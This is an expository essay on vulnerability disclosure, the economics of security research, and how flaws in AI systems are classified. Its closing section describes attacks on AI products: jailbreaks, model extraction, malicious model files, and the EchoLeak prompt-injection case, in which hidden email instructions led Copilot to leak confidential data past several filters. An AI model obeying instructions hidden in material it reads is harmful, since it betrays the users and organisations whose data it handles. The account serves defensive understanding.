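# Security research as a public good: vulnerability disclosure, secure-by-design policy and the security of AI systems

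## Who finds security flaws and how they get fixed

Software makers review and test their code before release but still miss many mistakes, and serious ones survive for years in widely used programs. The person who notices one often works at a university, at another company, or at home in the evenings. An independent security researcher, or finder, looks for flaws in a system without working for its maker or taking its direction. The maker, whether a company or a volunteer project, is called the vendor. The two usually follow a process called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately, the vendor prepares a fix, and the public learns of the flaw and the fix together. This process developed for conventional software, and developers of AI systems have recently begun to adopt it.

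*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw broadly, as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller to someone who asked an innocent question has a flaw, even though nobody attacked it. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break a security property: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody tampers with data or code) or availability (the system keeps running).

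### One vulnerability, from report to repair

React is a free code library, created at Meta, that developers use to build websites. In November 2025 Lachlan Davidson discovered that one part of it mishandled some of the requests that browsers send to a server. Someone without an account could send a specially built request and make the server run their own code. React (2025) rated the vulnerability 10.0, the top of the usual severity scale, in its public notice. Few vulnerabilities are that severe or get attention that fast, but the steps came in the normal order. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, the handbook of CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists them as discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment.

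Finders read code, try odd inputs by hand, or run fuzzers, programs that throw malformed input at software until something breaks. To confirm a suspected flaw, a finder writes a proof of concept, a small working demonstration that the fault does what the finder claims. A valid one can be hard to produce. Soon after React published its notice, people circulated demonstrations that worked only on a site whose developer had deliberately opened dangerous functions to visitors. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, warned that publications and even some vulnerability catalogues had repeated them, and that an administrator who relied on one might wrongly conclude that a server was safe.

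Davidson sent his report to Meta on 29 November through its bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports. The next step was triage, in which the vendor's staff check whether a report is true, judge how much harm the fault could do, and decide what to work on first. Meta's researchers confirmed Davidson's report the next day. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) says triage usually takes hours to days per report. Stenberg leads curl, a program for moving data over networks. In his experience, the fix is usually quick once somebody has confirmed the vulnerability, but deciding whether a report describes one is slow, because many reports describe real bugs that do not threaten security.

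The React team had a fix by 1 December. Because a published fix shows attackers where to look, the team spent two days working privately with hosting companies and other open-source projects to test the repair and put temporary defences in place. On 3 December it released the new versions with an advisory, a public notice of which versions were affected and what to install. The advisory carried the identifier CVE-2025-55182, a number from the CVE public catalogue of known vulnerabilities that lets administrators, scanning tools and news reports refer to the same fault. Next.js, a popular framework built on React, briefly had a second number for it. Next.js includes its own copy of React, so many tools that check a project's list of components did not recognise it as vulnerable. The catalogue later marked the second number as a duplicate, which Davidson conceded was technically correct.

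Both React and Davidson held back the technical details to give people time to install the fix. How long a finder should wait is an old dispute. In this case the delay lasted about 30 hours, until someone else's working demonstration was circulating and Davidson released his own. Amazon had already seen attempts by groups it links to the Chinese state within hours of the advisory, according to CyberScoop's *Attacks pinned to critical React2Shell defect surge, surpass 50 confirmed victims*.

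A fix protects a system only after someone installs it, and the time between release and installation is called the patch gap. About a week after the advisory, the security company Wiz found that half of the exposed systems still ran vulnerable code. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had given federal agencies until 26 December to patch, then moved the deadline two weeks earlier.

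JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026) traced what happened on one server in that gap. JPCERT/CC is a Japanese centre that handles reports of this kind. On the afternoon of 5 December, an intruder installed a program that mines cryptocurrency at the owner's expense. Over the next two days, several others added back doors. On the evening of 7 December, somebody replaced the website's content with a warning, in four languages, to patch CVE-2025-55182 at once. The owner learned of the intrusions when a user of the site reported the warning. What happened on this server was an incident, meaning an event in which harm has occurred, whereas the vulnerability was present on every server running the faulty code.

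Publishing a flaw also leads more people to look for others. Andrew MacPherson reported another flaw in React on the day of the advisory, and a researcher known as RyotaK reported one the next day. React (2025) recorded both reports when it published a new round of patches on 11 December.

Most cases are quieter. In February 2020 Stenberg made a mistake in curl that let an overlong host name spill into neighbouring memory. Stenberg (2023), in *how i made a heap overflow in curl*, wrote that it sat unnoticed for 1,315 days in code with over twenty billion installations, although the project repeatedly ran several automatic code analysers. Jay Satiro reported it on 30 September 2023 and wrote the patch himself. The project alerted a mailing list for operating-system distributors three days later and released the fix and the advisory together on 11 October, according to the dates in curl's *CVE-2023-38545*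 (2023). The bounty was 4,660 US dollars, curl's largest up to then.

### What each party wants

CERT/CC distinguishes the finder of a flaw from the reporter, who notifies the vendor, and the vendor from the deployer, who has to install the fix. One person or company often has more than one of these roles. Davidson was both finder and reporter, and a cloud company may be both vendor and deployer.

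Finders want the fault fixed, and most also want credit, money, or at least a competent reply. Shubham Shah, a well-known researcher, said in Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) that he could not see himself continuing to send original work to programmes that fail to distinguish him from someone with no track record. Vendors want time to repair the fault before attackers learn of it, and they also want to avoid bad publicity. Outsiders struggle to tell these two motives apart, which is one source of the mistrust between vendors and finders.

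An open-source project may be run without a company's support by maintainers, the people who look after the code and decide on its fixes. Many are volunteers with little time, so a report that includes a patch helps them far more than one without.

Coordinators are third parties that pass reports between finders and vendors. They matter most when a vendor does not answer, or when the same flaw affects many companies' products and the finder cannot contact them all. BSA, a software industry group, counts both national response teams and recognised bug bounty companies as coordinators.

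Users and deployers want to be safe without breaking what already works, but a hasty patch can break it. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration within about a week, and *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites reporting that the rush to patch may have caused them. Attackers want the patch gap to last. In the React case, they ranged from crude cryptocurrency miners to groups linked to ransomware and to the North Korean and Chinese states.

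### From threats to invitations

CERT/CC has coordinated disclosures since 1988, but for much of the time since, people who reported flaws to a vendor could not be sure whether it would investigate or threaten legal action. Most anti-hacking laws predate the idea of hacking for a good purpose. According to disclose.io's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards & Tools*, vendors have used these laws to suppress good-faith research and limit embarrassment, which has led other finders to keep quiet. Because disclose.io campaigns for researchers, this is one side's account.

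The change came largely through standard written terms for reporting flaws. Those who worked on them included a researcher known as RainForest Puppy, the bounty company Bugcrowd, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration and the US Justice Department, and disclose.io grew out of their combined efforts. The main product of this work is the vulnerability disclosure policy, a vendor's public statement of how to report flaws, what outsiders may test and how it will treat those who report. For example, the code-hosting company GitHub publishes a list of the kinds of finding it will not accept and asks for a working proof of concept with every report.

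Many disclosure policies now include a legal safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action over research done in good faith. The Justice Department and CISA both recommend one. HackerOne, which runs disclosure programmes for other organisations, turns on its standard safe harbor by default for new customers and offers a separate one for research on the behaviour of AI models. It lists the UK Ministry of Defence, General Motors and the US Postal Service among the organisations that offer a safe harbor. HackerOne sells these programmes and has reason to praise them, but it is a real change for a defence ministry to invite strangers to test its systems. The promise covers only legal action by the organisation that makes it and does not bind prosecutors or other companies.

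In 2026, programs that invited reports of security flaws began to receive more than the people running them could handle. Language models had made it easy to write an expert-looking report of a flaw that did not exist. On 1 February curl ended its bug bounty, which had run since April 2019 according to LWN's *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program*. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reported that Google's bounty for open-source software has taken no new submissions since 1 October and will stay closed until a review in early 2027.

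By then, the main problem had shifted from junk reports to the large number of real flaws that stronger models had been finding since the spring. Mozilla used Anthropic's models to find and fix 271 bugs for a single release of its Firefox browser, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). OpenSSL, which supplies much of the internet's encryption, went from about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70, its team told Infosecurity Magazine (*How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained in May that different people were using the same tools to find the same flaws, and each reporting them.

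The forecast of 66,000 published vulnerabilities for the year, made before the summer, proved far too low. Hendrix and Faler put the count above 100,000 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. That figure somewhat overstates the danger, because some catalogues had been adding old records, and in June the share of vulnerabilities that needed quick action was holding steady. Maintainers still face the full workload, because they have to read each report before they know whether it needs quick action.

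### The layers of an AI system

Products such as chatbots and coding assistants contain a lot of ordinary software, which outsiders can search for ordinary vulnerabilities. They also contain a model, and the way the developer supplies it determines how much of it outsiders can examine. A hosted model runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, and people use it through a website or an API, an interface for other programs. For a downloadable model, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model.

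| Layer | What an outsider can examine in a hosted model | What an outsider can examine in a downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| Data: the text, images and code used in training | Only what the model's answers give away | The same, unless the developer also publishes the data |
| Weights | Nothing directly; a finder can only send inputs and study outputs | Everything; a finder can inspect, alter and retrain them |
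| Serving software: the programs that load the weights and answer requests | Little without touching the company's own machines, which calls for permission | All of it on the finder's own computer, including the source code where it is open |
| Application: the product around the model, with its instructions and filters | Its behaviour, through an ordinary account and under the provider's terms | Any application the finder builds; other companies' products need those companies' consent |
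| Tools: the browser, mailbox or command line that an agent, a model able to take actions, can call | Those the product offers, with test accounts and dummy data | Any tools the finder connects on a private machine |

Many products can use the same model. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through a website, an API or other companies' software, such as the code editor Cursor. A fault in Cursor may come from the model's weights, Cursor's instructions to the model, or a tool that Cursor lets the model call. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a fault they need to know the model's version and how the user accessed it, but most reporting forms have a fixed field for the model's name and none for these details.

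Flaws in AI models are also fixed differently. React's engineers could find the faulty code, rewrite it and test the result. When a model gives an answer it should have refused to give, there is usually no single faulty part of the weights to rewrite, so developers retrain the model or put a filter around it. A change to a hosted model can reach every user at once, which nearly eliminates the patch gap, but people who downloaded a model still have the old weights. People also disagree over whether a bad answer is a vulnerability. Google, for example, takes reports of prohibited content through a different channel from its bounty for security flaws.

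Davidson's report worked because he could examine the code, Meta could confirm the flaw by running a demonstration, changing a few lines fixed it, and site owners could install the fix. Which of these conditions also hold for AI systems?

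## In what sense security research is a public good

When the curl project fixed the memory flaw that Jay Satiro had reported, almost everyone who benefited paid nothing towards the repair, and most never knew about the flaw. Economists use two terms for such cases, public good and externality. A public good, such as street lighting, is non-rival (many people can use it at once without leaving less for each other) and non-excludable (its provider cannot withhold it from people who do not pay). An externality is an effect of a decision on people who had no say in it and whose gains or losses the decision-maker has no reason to consider. Externalities can be harmful, as when a server's owner leaves it unpatched and intruders use it to attack other companies, or helpful, as when someone reports a flaw and strangers benefit.

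Security research produces the finder's knowledge that a flaw exists, the fix a vendor makes from that knowledge, and, once enough people install the fix, slightly safer systems in general. The term "public good" suits some of these products better than others.

### A secret, a fix and a safer network

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, describe vulnerabilities as non-rivalrous, because several parties can hold the same information at once. But a holder can exclude others by keeping the information secret, and can also sell it. They write that malicious buyers will almost always pay more for it than the vendor will. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied the same trade. According to its announcement, *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), the price of an exploit, a working program that takes advantage of a flaw, mostly reflects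 its inherent value and short supply, and labour accounts for little of it.

Another difficulty with knowledge of an unfixed flaw is that attackers can use it as easily as defenders can. This makes it an exception to the usual advice to give non-rival goods, such as mathematical proofs, away because an extra user leaves no less for anyone else. If a thousand administrators and one attacker learn of a flaw at the same time, some administrators will switch off the affected feature, and the attacker will look for those who haven't. Whether sharing the knowledge does good or harm depends on who learns of the flaw and whether they can do anything about it yet. Once most people have installed a fix, the knowledge is much safer to share, and programmers can study the mistake to avoid repeating it.

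A fix is closer to the textbook public good, since a second copy costs almost nothing. Whether the vendor can exclude anyone depends on how it distributes the software. Anybody can download curl's fixes, but a company that sells software could reserve its fixes for customers with a support contract. Economists call a good that is non-rival but excludable a club good. Even a free fix has a downside for people who install it late, as the React case showed.

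General security fits the definition of a public good best. Nobody can stop a company from benefiting when the systems around it are well maintained, and its benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. But this security is the sum of many private decisions to patch, and the owner of each server keeps much of the gain from patching it, so only part of the gain reaches others.

### Why no single firm pays

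Suppose a piece of research costs $100,000 and would spare each of 1,000 firms an expected loss of $2,000. The total benefit is $2 million, twenty times the cost. But a firm that funded the research by itself would spend $100,000 to save $2,000, so no firm funds it.

If each of the 1,000 firms contributed 100 dollars, they would cover the bill, but a firm that refuses still gets the fix if the others pay. A smaller group could also cover it. If 51 firms each paid 1,961 dollars, each would come out 39 dollars ahead, while the other 949 would each gain 2,000 dollars without paying, so every firm in the group would rather be outside it.

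The outcome changes if one firm has much more to lose. A cloud company that expected to lose 150,000 dollars would on its own pay for the research, and everyone else would benefit. Some research is done this way. Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes critical open-source projects, since 2016, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. Google uses open-source code heavily, and so do its competitors.

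Varian modeled the general version of this problem in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Two people choose how much effort, x₁ and x₂, to put into a system that works with probability P(F(x₁, x₂)), where F describes how their efforts combine. Person i gains vᵢ if the system works and gives up cᵢ for each unit of effort, so the expected payoff is P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ. Varian compared three forms of F, which he illustrated with the walls of a city under siege.

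With total effort, F is the sum of everyone's effort, as when a wall's strength depends on the combined work of its builders. The person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. That person always does too little, because they count only their own benefit. They may also be the wrong person to do it, if someone else could have done it at lower cost.

In the weakest-link case, F is the smallest effort anyone makes, as when attackers climb a wall at its lowest point. Nobody has a reason to build higher than the neighbour with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost, so that neighbour's effort determines how safe everybody is.

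In the best-shot case, F is the largest effort, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters. Varian's model gives the same result as in the total-effort case, where one party contributes and the other free rides.

Varian did not apply these cases to finding and patching, but they fit fairly well. Finding a particular flaw is a best-shot task, because once one honest person has reported it, a second report adds little. Searching a whole program is closer to total effort, because different people look in different places. Patching inside a company's network is a weakest-link task, because an intruder needs only one neglected server. The fit is looser across the internet, where an unpatched server mostly endangers its owner. Varian also showed that, when people's costs differ, adding more people makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less so. More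 finders therefore help, but having more administrators who must each install the fix makes it more likely that someone won't.

Reliability also depends on the order in which people act. In the total-effort case, Varian found that reliability is the same or lower when one person moves first and the other can see what they did, because the first may do nothing and leave the work to the second. A software vendor always moves first, so if it expects outsiders to test its product after release, it has less reason to test it beforehand.

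### The argument for support, and Rescorla's objection

The case for paying for more security research than the market provides has four premises:

1. Programs contain flaws that their vendors miss.
2. If nobody else finds these flaws first, attackers will find and use some of them.
3. Finding and repairing flaws prevents more harm than attackers do with the information that comes out along the way.
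4. Most of the benefit goes to people who do not pay the finder.

If all four are true, finders will do too little research unless somebody outside the market pays them. Few people dispute that vendors miss flaws, and the example of the thousand firms illustrates the free-riding. Whether attackers would have found the same flaws, and whether repair does more good than publication does harm, are questions of fact. In a 2004 workshop paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla argued that the evidence did not support the usual answers.

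He compared two histories of one flaw. In the first, an honest finder reports it and the vendor publishes a fix. Attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement and break into systems whose owners have not yet patched, at a cost of Cpub. In the second history, the finder keeps quiet. If no attacker ever discovers the flaw, it does no harm. If one does, a small circle exploits it in secret, at a cost of Cpriv, until somebody notices. The vendor then publishes a fix and the public round of attacks follows anyway. If p is the chance that attackers rediscover the flaw, reporting it lowers the expected cost only when:

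p × (Cpriv + Cpub) > Cpub

The finder who reports a flaw accepts a definite cost to prevent a loss that might never happen. In the example above, an expected loss of 2,000 dollars per firm might mean a 10 per cent chance of losing 20,000. If the true chance is 1 per cent, the total benefit of the research drops from 2 million dollars to 200,000. If firms that patch late then lose more than 100,000 dollars in total after the announcement, the research has done net harm.

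The value of p depends on how many flaws a program has. If it has only a few, attackers are likely to find the same ones as honest finders, and each repair leaves attackers noticeably less to find. If it has a nearly endless number, fixing one changes almost nothing.

Rescorla used ICAT, a US government index of published vulnerabilities, to test whether the supply of flaws was shrinking. He took 1,678 entries for the programs with the most recorded flaws and examined four operating-system releases: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. If finders were using up the flaws in a release, reports should have become rarer as it aged. He found no statistically reliable decline in any of the four. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Even when he did not correct for known biases that exaggerated the decline,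 half the flaws remained after about two and a half years.

He concluded that nobody could show that finding and disclosing flaws improved security enough to justify the effort, and suggested moving some of that effort into faster patching and recovery. He limited this claim to the routine discovery of familiar kinds of flaw. Research into new kinds of flaw, or into ways of finding flaws automatically, might well be worth the effort. He also had no measure of how hard people had searched, so a steady flow of reports might have come from more people looking for fewer remaining flaws.

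Other specialists objected to Rescorla's argument on a mailing list that June. Thor Lancelot Simon said that, in his experience, other people were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla replied that this had not been studied enough. Arnold Reinhold complained that the argument treated attackers as a single group, when organised criminals and hostile governments were probably collecting flaws for later use. Ariel Waissbein thought the real benefit came when the security community learned from its mistakes and built general solutions. Rescorla's inequality omits this benefit, which is a public good in the ordinary sense because a lesson about writing safer code is useful to every programmer.

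### Whether the supply of flaws shrinks

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tested Rescorla's result on better data. They chose OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long put security first, because they reasoned that if it showed no improvement, less careful projects presumably would not either.

They began with the version released in May 1998 and used the project's security page and four public databases to gather every vulnerability reported up to November 2005. Then they searched old versions of the source code by hand to find when each flaw had entered. ICAT could not provide these dates because it often omitted older versions that were also vulnerable.

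Of 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were already in the 1998 version. Ozment and Schechter counted 58 reports of these old flaws in the first half of the seven-and-a-half-year period and 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. They estimated from a model fitted to the data that people had found about two thirds of the old flaws by the end. But half of the old flaws that were found took at least 2.6 years to find.

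This answers Rescorla for one carefully maintained system. But Ozment and Schechter could not measure the effort spent looking for flaws, a weakness Rescorla had admitted in his own study. People may have reported fewer old flaws because they had lost interest in old code. A short list of known flaws may only mean that few people have looked. In 2014, for example, two parties independently found Heartbleed, a severe vulnerability that had been in OpenSSL for years. The project then received far more scrutiny, and by the end of 2016 people had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities in it, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020).

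Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. Both became less vulnerable with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code. In 2026, Mozilla used Anthropic's models to find hundreds more bugs in Firefox. The two findings are compatible if the number of flaws that people could find with their existing tools had been shrinking. New tools then made it possible for both attackers and defenders to find others.

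### How often two people find the same flaw

Two research teams published estimates of rediscovery in 2017. Herr and colleagues collected records of severe vulnerabilities in four widely used programs and counted those that at least two separate parties had reported. In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied zero-days, which are vulnerabilities unknown to the vendor. Their data came from a private group whose members were active in what Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* calls the gray and white markets for exploits. Ablon and Bogart checked how many of the group's flaws had later become public.

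| Study | Sample | Share rediscovered |
|---|---|---|
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome, 2009–2017: 1,798 vulnerabilities | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Firefox, 2012–2016: 472 | 14.0% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android, 2015–2016: 352 | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues | OpenSSL, 2014–2016: 57 | 3.5% |
| Herr and colleagues | All four: 2,679 | 12.7% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Privately held exploits, 2002–2016: 207 | 5.76% within a year |

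RAND's rediscovery rate was only 0.87 per cent after 90 days and reached 40 per cent after 14 years, the longest period in the data, as CyberScoop reported. RAND used a very different sample from Herr and colleagues. It studied flaws that professionals had turned into working exploits and kept to themselves, while Herr and colleagues counted flaws that people had voluntarily reported to the makers of popular software.

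Herr and colleagues had to revise their first version because it counted some automatic reports from Google's own testing system as separate discoveries. The corrected rates are probably still too low. The data include a second report only if it arrived between the first report and the public fix, and anyone who planned to exploit a flaw would not have reported it. OpenSSL's rate also leaves out Heartbleed, the best-known case of rediscovery, because the project's records credit only one of its finders.

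With these rates in Rescorla's inequality, reporting a flaw looks hard to justify. At 12.7 per cent, reporting is justified only if secret exploitation would do nearly seven times as much damage as the public attacks that follow an announcement, and at 5.76 per cent, more than sixteen times as much. At the 14-year rate of 40 per cent, one and a half times as much damage would justify it. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Ablon, Herr and colleagues, 2017) gives two explanations for low rates. Flaws may be so numerous that disclosing one protects people only modestly, or so hard to find that few others will find them.

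But RAND's data also weaken Rescorla's case. He thought secret exploitation was unlikely to add much cost, partly because he had seen a claim that attackers' secrets leak after about a month. RAND found that a zero-day lasts 6.9 years on average before it becomes public and gets a fix. A criminal group or a government can do far more damage in seven years than in a month, even if it uses the flaw sparingly to avoid detection, so Reinhold's worry about stockpiles was reasonable.

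The harm that follows public disclosure (Cpub) also varies. Rescorla noted that the balance would change if a vendor could fix a flaw without revealing it. The developer of a hosted AI model can often do this by fixing the flaw before announcing anything. Cpub is then close to zero, and reporting is worthwhile at almost any rate of rediscovery. For a downloadable model, the harm may continue as long as people run the old weights.

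The 2017 rates also predate language models that can search code. The duplicate reports that Torvalds complained about suggest that p has risen since, because attackers can run the same tools. If so, there is a stronger case than in 2017 for finding and fixing flaws and for shorter deadlines before publication, though a report achieves little until somebody acts on it.

### Repair has become scarcer than discovery

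Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Claude to look for software vulnerabilities, and the company keeps a public dashboard of those it has disclosed. In June 2026 the Atlantic Council summarised the results so far. Anthropic said that its Mythos model had scanned more than a thousand open-source projects and produced 23,019 findings, and Anthropic estimated that 6,202 of these were of high or critical severity. The company had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects, which had patched 97 of them.

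That is about 6 per cent of the reports. All the numbers are Anthropic's own, and outsiders could check very little of the data because Anthropic had revealed the details of only 27 entries. Many maintainers had probably received their reports only recently, so the share patched should have risen since. Even so, most of the reported vulnerabilities had not been patched, and Anthropic had passed on only about 7 per cent of its findings. It has since called human validation a bottleneck in its research.

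Maintainers face the same shortage. At curl, for example, the rate of security reports doubled within a year. Writing a fix is a best-shot task in Varian's sense, but for most projects only a handful of people know the code well enough to attempt it, and having more people finding vulnerabilities does not increase that number.

Varian also modelled a contest between a defender and an attacker. The attacker gives up if the defender's effort costs less, relative to what they stand to gain, than the attacker's does. Otherwise the defender has to do everything possible, and the attacker keeps pushing. A tool that cut both sides' costs by the same proportion would not change which side has the advantage, but AI models have probably cut them unequally. Anthropic's security team said that Mythos Preview had turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours,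 for roughly 2,000 dollars each. The defender still has to check the report, write a patch that breaks nothing else, and persuade people to install it.

Bug bounties pay people to look for vulnerabilities, which made sense when discoveries were scarce. When anyone with an AI subscription can search for them, a bounty attracts more reports than a small team can read, as happened at curl before it ended its bounty. Projects that still have money for rewards might do better to pay for tested patches.

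Anthropic, meanwhile, offers open-source maintainers free vulnerability discovery through its OSS Scanner, which Help Net Security described in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*. The scanner uses the company's strongest models to examine a project periodically and emails the results to its maintainers without anyone at Anthropic reviewing them first. Penetration testers, who break into systems with permission, checked 97 serious findings that an early version produced across 48 projects. They judged 85 good enough for Anthropic's normal disclosure process. Another 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was wrong.

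If those results hold up, false reports will take little of the maintainers' time. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Help Net Security that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's were now as good as those from people and sometimes better. He said an engineer can immediately verify a report that includes a real exploit. But Anthropic published the test results itself, and it admits that the scanner can overstate severity or misunderstand what a project considers safe. Maintainers now do the checking that Anthropic's reviewers used to do.

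The company seems aware of this. It sets no 90-day deadline for findings that nobody has validated, lets projects pause the reports, and intends the service for teams that already keep up with the serious reports they receive. This is sensible, but the projects furthest behind on their reports benefit least.

### Who could pay

Vendors, where they exist, are the obvious candidates to pay. Varian found that in the total-effort case, the best fine falls on whoever can reduce the risk at the lowest cost, and equals the losses that a failure causes everyone else. For commercial software, that is usually the company that wrote the code. For weakest-link problems such as patching, he found that a court should instead set a standard of care and charge those who fall below it. Neither rule suits a volunteer project, because a maintainer who faced a fine for a flaw in free software would have good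 reason to stop maintaining it. The companies that build products on that software are the better source of money.

Governments can solve the problem of the thousand firms directly, because they can tax every firm. They could fund maintainers, and also the public catalogues and coordination centres that everyone depends on. In the United States, the institutions that track vulnerabilities have record backlogs and too little money, according to the Atlantic Council. Governments also have a conflict of interest. Herr and colleagues describe a US process in which officials decide whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence and police work. Finders may hesitate to report a flaw to an agency that might prefer to leave it unfixed, so public money for repair would be easier to trust if it came from a different part of government.

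AI laboratories can find flaws more cheaply than anyone else, and doing so has added to maintainers' workload. They also depend on open-source code. OpenAI disclosed that in April 2026 an attack linked to North Korea had affected a developer tool it used. But a long list of discoveries is also good advertising for a model. The Atlantic Council warned the laboratories against treating open-source projects as test beds or using their findings to win business contracts. It asked them to publish more data and give maintainers more direct help. A laboratory would also be a poor choice as the only funder of people who test its products, because their independence would be in doubt.

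Foundations can pool contributions, which gives each donor some assurance that others are paying too. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced 12.5 million dollars in grants to help maintainers sort and fix the new reports. The money came from Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the foundation was mainly pooling money from vendors and laboratories. The sum is large by the standards of volunteer projects, but it comes to about 540 dollars for triage and repair of each of the 23,019 findings from Anthropic's scans alone.

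## What counts as a vulnerability in an AI system

Anthropic's scans looked for flaws in ordinary code, where a maintainer can ask whether an attacker could use a flaw to break confidentiality, integrity or availability. That test is harder to apply to an AI model. Suppose a user talks a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, although its developer trained it to refuse. The developer's safeguard has failed, but nobody has stolen data, altered code or stopped a server. Vendors disagree about whether this is a vulnerability, and a vendor's answer affects whether the finder gets paid and whether anyone else hears about the problem.

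### Is AI just software?

In August 2023, CISA officials Lai and Spring argued in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that AI is a type of software and that its makers should follow established security practices, including the use of CVE identifiers. On this view, a flaw is a vulnerability if it breaks a security property, however it does so. A customer whose private messages leak suffers the same harm whether the attacker sent a malicious database command or a misleading email that an AI assistant obeyed. Vendors could also use their existing reporting channels and triage staff for AI products straight away.

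Reported cases give this view some support. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* (April 2026) lists 17 kinds of weakness that matter for AI products, of which only four are specific to AI. The other 13, such as a missing permission check, occur in all sorts of software. MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the list, notes that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities have these ordinary causes.

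Lai and Spring accepted that some problems would remain after AI developers adopted ordinary practices. For example, an altered image can make a car misread the road. They thought such inputs were similar in concept to the bad inputs programmers already guard against, but different in practice.

Other specialists think the difference matters more, because of how models acquire their behaviour. A chatbot learns which requests to refuse through training, not from rules that someone wrote, and it may refuse a request one day and answer the same request the next. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) argue that reports about models therefore have to meet a statistical standard of evidence, and that concerns such as bias go beyond what security teams usually handle.

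The best argument for treating learned behaviour differently is that the vendor may only be able to make a bad answer rarer, which makes it unclear when a finder who is waiting for a fix should publish. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* makes the related point that the systems companies use to share information on vulnerabilities rest on the assumption that a patch or a change of settings will resolve the problem.

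NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes a position between these two, comparing a model to a database. If a website passes visitors' text straight to its database, an attacker can extract secrets, and programmers blame the website because the database worked as designed. NVIDIA thinks a model that produces a bad output is also working as designed, and that the fault lies with the application that failed to control access or check for malicious queries. It makes one exception, for a model that somebody deliberately sabotaged through its training data, because users can identify the specific file of weights.

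The comparison works only if there is a safe way to use the model. Programmers can protect a database by strictly separating commands from visitors' text, but a language model reads its instructions and the user's documents together as ordinary language. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that no one can check free-form language as strictly as structured input. A developer may therefore do everything right and still produce an unsafe application. NVIDIA also makes AI models, so it has an interest in who gets blamed.

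### Five test cases

The two views give the same answer for some flaws and different answers for others.

| Case | Property broken | Who suffers | Does it reproduce? | Can the vendor fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a model file runs hidden code | Integrity, and often the other two | Whoever opens the file | Reliably | Yes |
| A prompt injection leaks a user's data | Confidentiality | The user and their employer | Often, but wording and context matter | It can block a particular route, but the general weakness remains |
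| Someone extracts a model or its training data | Confidentiality | The developer, or people whose data the model learned from | Over many queries | Partly, by limiting access and output |
| A jailbreak works across topics | None directly; it breaks the developer's own policy | Possibly people outside the conversation | At some measurable rate | Partly; the developer can make it harder |
| A chatbot gives a false answer | None, unless an attacker caused it | Whoever relies on the answer | Sometimes | The developer can make errors rarer |

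The model file is the easiest case. Some file formats can hold program code as well as weights, and software that opens such a file may run the code. Both sides call this a vulnerability because it has nothing to do with what the model learned, but they still have to decide which product has the flaw. NVIDIA attributes the flaw to the software that opens the file. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, general-purpose malicious code is not a vulnerability, but a product altered to make it malicious may be one. A sabotaged copy of a well-known model could therefore qualify for a CVE identifier too.

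EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is an example of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to an employee's email and files. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security showed Microsoft that an outsider could exploit the flaw by emailing hidden instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could read the email along with internal documents, follow the instructions, and send confidential information to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory on 11 June. It knew of no attack on any customer.

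EchoLeak is clearly a vulnerability if the test is whether a security property was broken. But people who think learned behaviour is different can point to how much the fix left undone. Aim's attack got past a filter for injected instructions, a filter for links, and a browser rule about which sites Copilot's answers could contact. Microsoft could block that route without making the model reliably distinguish instructions from documents.

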